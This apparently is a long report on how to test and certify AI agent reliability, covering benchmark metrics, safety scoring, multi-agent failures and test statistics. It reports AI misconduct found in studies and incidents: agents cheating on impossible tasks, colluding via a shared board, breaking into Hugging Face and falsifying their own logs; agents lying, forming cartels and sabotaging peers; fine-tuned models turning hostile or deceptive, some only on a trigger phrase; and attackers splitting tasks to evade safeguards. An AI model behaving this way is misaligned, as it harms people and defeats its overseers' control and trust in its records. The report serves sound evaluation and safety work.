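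Calibration and the Brier score both depend partly on accuracy. If an agent claims 100% confidence every time, both scores equal its accuracy, so a more accurate model scores better even if it is no better at recognising its own errors. The team found severe overconfidence on τ-bench, so some of the apparent improvement in calibration there may be due to higher accuracy. Discrimination is a better guide to whether the confidence ratings are useful.

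The ratings also come after the agent has finished, when a reviewer can still check a draft report but can't stop a refund the agent has issued. A scheme that relies on the agent to ask for help would have to test the agent's confidence before it acts.

### Why safety stays out of the average

For safety, GPT-4o read the record of each task and looked for broken rules. In τ-bench these include checking a customer's identity, charging the correct amount and making no changes without permission. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. For the tasks with violations, the testers took the worst violation in each and gave it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight. Together they give

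$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

which is 1 minus the chance of a violation multiplied by its average severity.

Suppose an agent permanently deletes a customer's records in one task out of 100 and breaks no rules in the others. Its compliance is 0.99, its harm score is 0 and its safety score is 0.99. Suppose this agent and a perfectly safe one both score 0.80 for consistency, robustness and predictability. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, the first agent would get 0.8475 and the second 0.85, a difference hardly any buyer would notice.

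Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score for this reason. That score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with the Brier score used to measure predictability. They treat safety as a hard constraint, much like the floors in an Agent Reliability Profile, but let the organisation deploying the agent set the minimum. In *New Paper* they added that they were still working on how to measure safety.

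Reporting safety separately only partly solves the problem, since a score of 0.99 looks excellent even if the agent lost the other 0.01 for deleting a database. The severity weights are also lenient. The judge's instructions label scores from 6 to 8 out of 10 as "high" severity and give exposing personal data as an example, but the formula treats any score up to 8 as medium at most and gives it no more than half weight. A certificate should list each serious violation so that a buyer can read what happened.

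### Results for 15 models

The models came out between March 2024 and May 2026. Over that time accuracy rose steadily, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The table gives the lowest and highest scores on Princeton's tracker, averaged over the two benchmarks. Higher scores are always better, so a high harm score means violations were mild.

| Group | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
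|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency | Cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Data and tool formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness | Paraphrase | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
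| Predictability | Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 0.39 | 0.88 |

In late November 2026, the tracker still listed these 15 models, all at least six months old. The newest were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Princeton noted that it had not yet evaluated Claude Opus 4.8. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

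Sensitivity to wording is the most troubling result for contextual reliability. The model with the highest overall reliability on GAIA answers 68.5% of the original questions correctly, but its paraphrase score of 0.77 implies that it answers about 53% of the reworded ones correctly. The drop is generally smaller on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent handling airline requests has only a few sensible actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does little damage, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to a completely different search.

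Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but it has stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones. The most accurate of the 15 models completes 80% of its tasks but has a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence ratings do little to identify the 20% it fails.

The newest models also break far fewer rules than earlier ones. Wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation on τ-bench. Serious violations are rare, but the test has only 26 tasks, so it would miss many kinds of rare failure.

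Larger models are not always more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. Agents also tend to take similar actions from run to run, but in a different order.

A buyer should be wary of using one benchmark to judge an agent for a different kind of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's consistency as 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA. A certificate based on τ-bench's airline tasks would give too much confidence to a company that wanted a research assistant.

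The overall gains in reliability look small partly because of the scale. Overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the models, while accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80%. The weakest model starts with a high reliability score, partly because it fails consistently, which leaves less room for improvement. *New Paper* acknowledges that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without its progress being slow, and that a straight line through the early results would reach perfect reliability in three years. The team doesn't expect this to happen because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. This assumption is reasonable but has not yet been established.

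### What the protocol leaves out

Two benchmarks cover very little of what companies want agents to do. Rabanser and colleagues also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. Another scaffold might retry failed calls or check the agent's work, and produce a different profile with the same model. The scores therefore may not apply to a vendor's product.

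The team chose the changes the agents faced, and most models now score close to 1 on faults and formats. The models could have become robust, or the tests could be too easy. The team leans towards harder tests, since theirs don't include a database moving to a new structure or a tool changing version. They also excluded deliberate attacks. They recommend benchmarks that generate new variations instead of repeating a fixed set.

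In real use, inputs and conditions may also change at the same time. A customer may make an oddly worded request just as the booking system is failing, and an agent that can handle either problem may not handle both. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a benchmark that combines repeated runs, graded changes to the task and graded infrastructure failures in a single "reliability surface". A certificate could use such a surface to state how far conditions can worsen before performance falls below a set minimum.

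Using GPT-4o as the safety judge adds another source of error. If the judge misses a certain kind of wrong refund, it will miss it for every model, and all the compliance scores will be too high. The team lists human validation of the safety scores as future work. For a certificate, an assessor could have people read a random sample of the records, including those the judge passed, and report how often they disagreed with the judge.

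The team argues that these metrics could have exposed the weaknesses behind the Replit deletion before release. But a tester would have had to think of including a code freeze and a live database in the tasks, because a severity score can only register a deletion if the agent has something to delete.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues point out that current agents are far from perfect, so the pattern of their failures still matters. They accept the objection that better models will make these measurements unnecessary, but only for perfect agents, which are automatically consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence every time. In *New Paper* they estimate that reliability would stop being a separate concern for autonomous, high-stakes work at an accuracy between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a day would make ten wrong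 payments a day at the lower accuracy and one every ten days at the higher.

They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such figures. They may be wrong about narrow products with simple tasks, which could reach them much sooner than a general assistant. Even then, a buyer would need to know whether the one wrong payment was for $10 or $10 million, which accuracy doesn't measure.

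Another objection is that consistency isn't always good. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may handle an obstacle better than one that always follows the same plan. The team replies that users can change the metrics' weights or drop the dimensions that conflict with their purpose.

A company testing its own agent can sensibly choose its own weights for the metrics. In certification, however, each vendor will choose weights that suit its product, and the overall scores will no longer be comparable. A scheme could avoid this by fixing the metrics for each type of use before testing begins. For instance, an agent that decides refunds should give customers in the same situation the same answer, but it needn't look up their details in the same order.

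### The same model in a different context

Besides changing the task, a tester can change the model's context, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and documents that an organisation supplies to it. Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, kept the model fixed and gave it three versions of its context in several regulated fields. The poor version had a vague role, weak guidance on tools and few source documents. The structured version had clear limits, precise tool descriptions and better sources. The hardened version added stronger rules, separated untrusted text from instructions, and required confirmation before the agent changed anything.

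He scored the context on seven criteria, separately from the agent's behaviour, and found that several criteria predicted corresponding behaviour by the agent. For example, agents with better source material invented fewer facts, and agents with clearer tool descriptions used their tools better. The weakest context could cost the least per call and lead to the most dangerous behaviour, so a company that trimmed its instructions to save money might make its agent less reliable without changing the model.

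Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, whose software scored both the context and the behaviour, so he has a commercial interest in showing that context scores are useful. The structured version improved the role, the tools and the sources together, so it is hard to tell which improvement caused which effect, including the drop in invented facts. Changing one element at a time would separate their effects, and another group could repeat the work with its own scoring.

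The claim that context affects behaviour is much less doubtful than the claim that these seven scores predict it. This effect is another reason to attach reliability claims to deployments, since banks that buy the same agent but write their own instructions are running different configurations. An assessor could check a bank's instructions for contradictions and missing rules before paying for expensive tests, but a good context score would justify running those tests, not replace them.

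### Testing with real users

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. None of the twelve metrics measures this probability. Rabanser and colleagues say that it cannot yet be calculated for agents in general, because there is no agreement on what counts as a failure, which requests an agent will receive, or under what conditions it will work. For a single deployment, a written scope can settle much of what counts as a failure and what the conditions are, but someone has to observe real use to learn what people ask and how often.

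Simulated customers are a poor substitute for real ones here. In τ-bench, a model plays a customer with a written identity and goal. Real customers forget their booking numbers, change their minds, send half a message and ask about something else. They also act on what the agent tells them, as Lemkin did when he believed his data was gone. A test that ends when the database reaches the right state would miss any harm this causes.

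An agent's results also depend on the staff who work with it. The Princeton team wrote in *New Paper* that how well agents collaborate with people is "woefully under-theorized and under-measured". One approach they suggest is uplift studies, which examine how much a tool improves people's work. A bank could give the alert-triage agent to only half its analysts, then have experienced investigators review a sample of cases from both groups. The bank might find that the agent saves time on ordinary alerts but makes analysts more likely to dismiss unusual ones, which testing the agent alone would not reveal.

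The team also advises organisations to build tests from their own data. An airline could collect 200 real messages from customers who want to cancel a booking, remove the personal details, and run each message five times against a copy of its database. These would be better paraphrases than GPT-4o's because customers wrote them, and the airline would know from its records what most of those customers wanted. The airline could then see which kinds of wording cause trouble in its own deployment.

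Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to have testers state whether a result applies to an agent whose work a person reviews or to one that acts alone. It argues that 90% accuracy may be good enough for the first but not the second. It also asks that testers publish how results vary between runs and release transcripts, so that others can check what the agent did to reach its answer. A field trial should report the same things, along with how much help the staff gave. Otherwise, an agent that succeeds only because an employee corrects it would look ready to work unsupervised.

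Field trials also have serious limits. Often nobody knows the right answer until much later, if at all, and an airline can't break its live booking system to see how the agent reacts. Early mistakes also affect real customers. It therefore makes sense to start with repeated and disrupted tests on a copy of the system, then let the agent make suggestions to staff, and only later give it permission to act. Each step exposes the agent to conditions that the previous one left out, but a trial of a few weeks will still include few rare events or tasks that run for days.

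## Testing for failures that emerge from combination and long use

Every part of a system can pass its tests and the whole can still fail, because real tasks last longer than the tests, because agents pool their permissions or influence one another, or because someone has adapted the model since its developer tested it. Testing the parts and combining the results is therefore not enough to certify reliability, though it works for some other properties. For example, if no agent in a group can reach payroll records or obtain new permissions, the group can't reach those records either.

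### Errors over a long task

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, its chance of finishing n steps without an error is pⁿ, by the same arithmetic as pass^k.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that looks good in ten-step trials may therefore fail most of its hundred-step tasks.

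Real steps are rarely independent, and this can make the true figure better or worse. An agent that notices and repairs nine in ten of its own errors moves from the first row of the table to the second. But testers usually start a single step from a clean state, whereas the sixtieth step of a real task starts from whatever the first 59 left behind, including any wrong notes. If success per step fell from 99% to 97% halfway through, the agent would finish only 13% of its hundred-step tasks without an error. An assessor can't tell from short tests which effect will be larger.

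Recovering from errors probably matters more than avoiding them altogether. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of models that debated questions over several rounds. Of 500 debates that ended in the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, but groups stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failures and only 8% of the successes. That gap is partly a matter of definition, since a group that ends up wrong has failed to correct itself. It still suggests that planting an error halfway through a task would be a useful test of whether a system can recover.

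The best-known test of long runs is *Vending-Bench* by Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500. It orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Each task is simple, but a run can take more than 20 million tokens. Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of about $2,218, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run, however, it sold nothing and ended with $476. In failed runs, agents misread delivery dates, forgot orders or went off on strange tangents, and they rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's working memory filled up.

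Vendors have long since replaced those models, so the dollar figures are a poor guide to current products. The spread between runs is still the right thing to measure, because a buyer with one vending machine gets a single run rather than the average of five.

### Actions that agents can compose

Hsu and colleagues use a banking example to show that a group of agents can carry out an action that none of them is allowed to perform alone. One agent might retrieve customer data, a second draw up a transaction and a third submit it. An assessor who read each agent's access settings separately would pass all three. Their draft therefore requires a Profile for the whole system, which records the combined action class, the points in the chain where a control can stop it, and which agents may delegate to which.

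Attackers have already used this weakness. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its Claude models for espionage. Anderson (2026) writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the group split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic's safeguards failed because the harm lay in the combination of tasks. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes that many safety properties of individual agents do not carry over to groups.

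This is the easiest kind of combined failure to look for, because permissions are written down. A group of 20 agents contains 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, which is too many for a person to review. Software can check them all and trace every route from reading data to moving money. But agents also pass information through emails, shared files and comments in code, which a permissions map may leave out.

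### Agents that influence one another

Agents can also fail because of how they react to each other. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model had to translate the same program, each into a different language, and none knew about the others. Each instruction would have been harmless alone. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of theirs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.

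A group may also do worse than one agent with the same information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and split the facts among them so that the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

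*AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. In all 12, teams scored higher on the business goal and lower on ethics. In one task, a bank asked for ways to make its consumer loans more profitable. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics. The single agent had refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory. In the teams, specialists worked on their own parts without considering the whole, and some ignored colleagues who raised ethical concerns.

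The gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent. Shen and colleagues also designed the tasks to create a conflict. The study therefore supports their narrower conclusion that "single-agent safety results do not certify multi-agent deployments", but it doesn't show that teams are generally worse.

Researchers have compiled broader catalogues of failure by reading records of multi-agent systems at work. The most influential is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025). According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), expert annotators for the first version examined 150 tasks on five open-source frameworks for building such systems. They identified 14 kinds of failure and grouped them under poor design and specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. Clearer roles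 and better coordination helped but were not enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a later version with more than 1,600 records from seven frameworks.

Pitre and colleagues ran a newer and larger test of systems in which agents debate an answer. They ran 7,300 tasks, of which 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and analysed the 3,211 failures that had lasted more than one round. Going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often overrode a member who had the right answer. Letting the agents look up evidence had a far bigger effect, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. The models were mostly small and openly available, and debating exam questions is very different from running a bank's operations. But the result gives reason to doubt that adding more agents will make an unreliable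 one safe.

### Adapting a model can change unrelated behaviour

Companies often fine-tune a model, training it further on examples of their own work. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that this can change how the model behaves on unrelated matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it questions that were not about code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers expressed hostile or harmful views, while the original model gave no such answers.

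In one control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class. Training on the same code then had almost no such effect, so the effect depended on the apparent deception. In another version, the answers in the training data were insecure only when the request contained a particular phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers almost only when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed it.

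Other groups have since reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, and the models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on coding exercises would also sabotage work and deceive its developers. After standard safety training, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, so an assessor who relied on chat tests would have certified it.

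The training data in these experiments was deliberately bad, unlike most companies' data. The damage may also be easy to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless training examples. But a company can train on bad examples without knowing it. A bank that trained an alert-triage agent on its archive might include years of cases that hurried analysts had closed with invented reasons. Nobody knows how many such cases it would take to change a model's behaviour on other tasks. A certifier should therefore retest a fine-tuned model on work outside the task it was tuned for, even though vendors are most likely to think this part of the test unnecessary.

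Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a version of Vending-Bench in which agents run competing vending machines. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

### Why agents built on one model fail together

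Many safeguards assume that if one agent makes a mistake, another will catch it. Suppose an agent misses 5% of wrong payments, and a second agent that also misses 5% checks its work. If p is the chance that each misses an error and ρ is the correlation between them, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two agents check a bank's payments and each misses 5% of the wrong ones, the share that both miss depends on how correlated their misses are. With no correlation, both miss 0.25% of wrong payments. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 2.6%, about ten times as many. With perfect correlation they miss 5%, so the second agent the bank paid for catches no errors that the first one misses.

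Agents built on one model have the same weights, so they tend to act alike when given similar instructions. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of their code. That was harmless, but in another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all kept requesting a slot many times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different instructions and won't all be Claude.

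Switching vendors for the second agent should help, but it doesn't guarantee that the two agents' errors will be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Correlation also matters across customers. Suppose 800 banks use the same agent, and each bank's agent has a 1% chance of mishandling a new type of file in any month. If the failures are independent, about eight banks have a problem each month. If they share a single cause, nothing happens in 99 months out of 100, and in the other month all 800 agents fail at once. The average failure rate is the same, so a test of one deployment can't distinguish the two cases, although an insurer would find the second far more dangerous.

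### Two incidents from July 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started experiments that ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models and whose team spent six days at OpenAI.

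Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that a shared service let them leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. On 11 July, about 700 agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the board for some hours joined in.

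The 90% figure covers only agents that were already on the board, a small share of all those running. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already trying to cheat, so the group may have attracted badly behaved agents as much as it corrupted good ones. If it mainly attracted cheats, testing agents alone on impossible tasks would reveal most of the problem, but if it changed how agents behaved, only a test with many agents would. METR could not settle this by experiment because it had no access to the main model involved.

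The incident also casts doubt on the records that assessors rely on, so they need logs that the agent can't access. METR found that about 7% of the agents in some 1,300 transcripts had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications it found were small trials, but it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem on a smaller scale. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was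 only narrowly avoided.

Agents did such things in 10 of the 122 runs, but that 8% is not a general rate. Seventeen of the actions came from Mythos 5, most of them from one sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and in some runs faulty instructions led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

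Neither incident involved a product in ordinary use, but they show that the behaviour is possible and that two capable organisations running deliberate tests did not foresee it.

### What a certifier can do

The most direct response is to test the whole system on realistic tasks of realistic length. Hsu and colleagues list the kinds of scenario these tests need, including conflicting instructions, stale data, commands hidden in outside documents, late human handoffs and breakdowns in delegation between agents. A certifier could add an impossible task, since both incidents involved agents that believed their task was impossible. But whole-system tests are expensive and hard to score. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, faulty runs often finish without an error signal, and AI judges disagree about what went wrong. Models may also behave differently if they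 can detect that they are being tested.

A certifier can study interaction by simulating a population of agents and varying its size. Anthropic did this with groups of 10 to 80 agents that built a computer game together. Some older models got much less of their code accepted as the group grew, and a test with only ten agents would have understated this drop. But few developers publish such tests. Anderson found that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in the developers' published system cards, apart from some basic ones for Claude Opus 5.

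A simulated population is also too uniform, because real agents will belong to different companies, with different owners and private information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that can arise only in that situation, and notes that an act can be loyal to one owner and a failure for another. In Anthropic's market experiments, for example, agents that each had to maximise their own profit agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed their private channel, the agents matched prices through the public listings. Each agent was doing its job, so they would all have scored well on a test that assessed them one at a time.

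Staged release gradually replaces simulation with real use. A vendor might give an agent to 1% of customers, look for trouble and then expand access. This catches problems that nobody thought to simulate, if they appear quickly and at small scale. A first stage with only 50 agents would miss a failure that needs 500 on one shared service. A one-day stage could also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which began more than two days after the first message on the board.

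A certifier can turn an incident at one vendor into a test for the others. Aviation has learned a lot this way, but AI incidents are harder to reproduce. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators need to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Few certifiers have close to that much access. It is also unclear how well the tests would transfer to other systems. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that failures within one fixed system tend to be limited and to recur. That supports testing the same system for its past failures, but it is weak evidence about a different system. Vendors may also fix the exact case in the test without fixing its cause.

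All these methods are meant to predict behaviour, whereas a cap limits the damage whatever the agent does. If software outside the agent's control blocks payments over $1,000 and stops the agent after 20 payments a day, losses through payments can't exceed $20,000 a day. The assessor only has to show that the cap holds, which is much easier than showing that the agent will behave. AISI similarly concluded from its incident that containment shouldn't depend on the model complying with it.

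However, caps have to apply to the group as well as to each agent. If 700 agents each stay within the limit above, together they can still lose $14 million in a day. Hsu and colleagues include limits on how far a failure can spread between agents, as well as on the size and speed of transactions. Some harms are also hard to count. A cap on the number of emails would not have protected the volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive, since one convincing message could have been enough. Caps can also fail, as when OpenAI tried to isolate its agents but a service they shared gave them a way around the isolation. I still expect that a certifier with a limited budget would get more value from attacking the caps than from running another hundred ordinary scenarios.

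### How much of the space has anyone tested?

A list of scenarios covers only the failures that somebody thought of. Suppose a deployment has ten conditions that matter, such as the customer's language or the state of the network, and each has three settings. That makes 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings at least once. Software testers use this as a measure of coverage, but it applies only to the ten conditions on the list. Before July 2026, a tester would have had to think of adding "agents can leave each other messages through a shared service" to that list.

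A single list of failure types can miss many failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) sorted 1,196 failures from public software projects and 397 from research papers into 65 types. About 63% of the project failures and 67% of those from papers belonged to types with no match among the 14 identified by Cemri and colleagues. Much of this gap is due to scope, since Li and colleagues included single agents, broken tools and faulty infrastructure, but a certifier that adopted the shorter list would still have no test for most of the failures in the longer one. Even a long list depends on where its compilers looked, since the papers contained more failures of planning and reasoning, while the software projects contained more failures in carrying out actions.

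One possible measure is how often failures turn up that don't fit the list. Pitre and colleagues asked people to describe what had gone wrong in a sample of failed debates without seeing the team's catalogue of failures. About 93% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed types. Statisticians also have a simple estimate of how often new types will appear, known as Good–Turing:

$$\text{chance that the next failure is of a new type} \approx \frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{failures seen}}$$

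If an assessor has recorded 200 failures and 12 types have appeared only once, there is roughly a 6% chance that the next failure will be of a new type. A certificate could usefully report this figure. But it holds only if future failures arise under the same conditions as past ones, and those conditions change when a vendor adds agents or lengthens the tasks. It also doesn't account for severity, and an unseen type may be more serious than any recorded so far.

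McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) write in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* that reasonable coverage across thousands of different tasks would take immense effort, and propose building full benchmarks only for tasks that products are nearly ready to perform. Hsu and colleagues ask for a coverage record that shows which conditions, actions and safeguards the assessor tested and where the gaps are. This is sensible, but the record can show only gaps between things already on the list. There is no accepted measure of how much of the whole space a set of tests has covered, so a certificate can state the longest run, the largest group of agents and the caps that the assessor tested, but not the share of possible failures that the tests would have found.

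## How many tests a reliability claim needs

An assessor can measure how often one defined failure happens in one defined kind of work. For example, a vendor might want a certificate that its coding agent will almost never run a destructive command on live data without approval. If "almost never" means less than once in 1,000 tasks, the assessor can work out the number of tests required with fairly simple arithmetic.

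### What a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the agent does fail once in every 1,000 tasks. As with the steps of a long task, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is 0.999ⁿ. This is still 37% for 1,000 tests, so even a clean run of that length proves little. The assessor needs enough tests that an unacceptable agent would rarely survive them all, and by convention "rarely" usually means 5% of the time. If p is the failure rate to rule out and α is the accepted chance of being fooled, then

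$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With α = 0.05 and p = 0.001, the required number of tests is −2.9957 divided by −0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995 tests without a failure. At this α, n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n, so small samples support only weak claims. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which examines when a model should decline to answer, 41 cases without a failure supported an upper limit of 7% on the failure rate, and 22 cases supported a limit of 13%.

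The 95% confidence means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that an agent that has passed is 95% likely to be good enough, because that probability also depends on what share of the tested agents are bad.

Allowing one failure raises the number of tests to about 4,740, and allowing two raises it to about 6,300. The scheme has to set this allowance before testing starts and count every attempt. An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the failure-free test, but if its vendor can quietly take the test 14 times, the agent has a 51% chance of passing at least once.

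The test is also hard for good agents to pass. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 tests without a failure. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, the chance is 74%. A vendor that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs an agent that fails at about a tenth of the permitted rate, or a much longer test that allows some failures.

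### Failures too rare to test for

A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same arithmetic, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years on one machine.

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The average wait for a single failure would be over 1.1 million years on one test machine, and 114 years on 10,000 machines. They concluded that testing could not establish such low failure rates.

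Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently but that a tester can run quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the million years would shrink to 16 days. This is encouraging for some AI agents. One that prepares 20 wire transfers a month makes only 240 decisions a year, and a tester could run several years' worth in a day. However, Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it, as it does for a financial-crime narrative.

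Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked instead what an observer should believe after a clean test. For an observer with no strong prior opinion, they calculated

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

where t₀ is the number of failure-free hours so far. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000. Anyone who claims much more must be relying on something other than the test. In one of their examples, an observer sees 1,000 clean hours and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. To get there, the observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

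People often cite Littlewood and Strigini's original paper on ultra-high dependability as setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. In a short retrospective 20 years later, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the scoring were right. People assessing AI systems have the same difficulty. If the scoring software misses half of all failures, 2,995 apparently clean tests rule out only failure rates above one in 500.

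In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the failure-free formula to automated cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars really were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

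Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports about 221 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026. That is less than the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required in the best case, but it is enough to assess harms that happen more often. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance. This is a 94% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 50.

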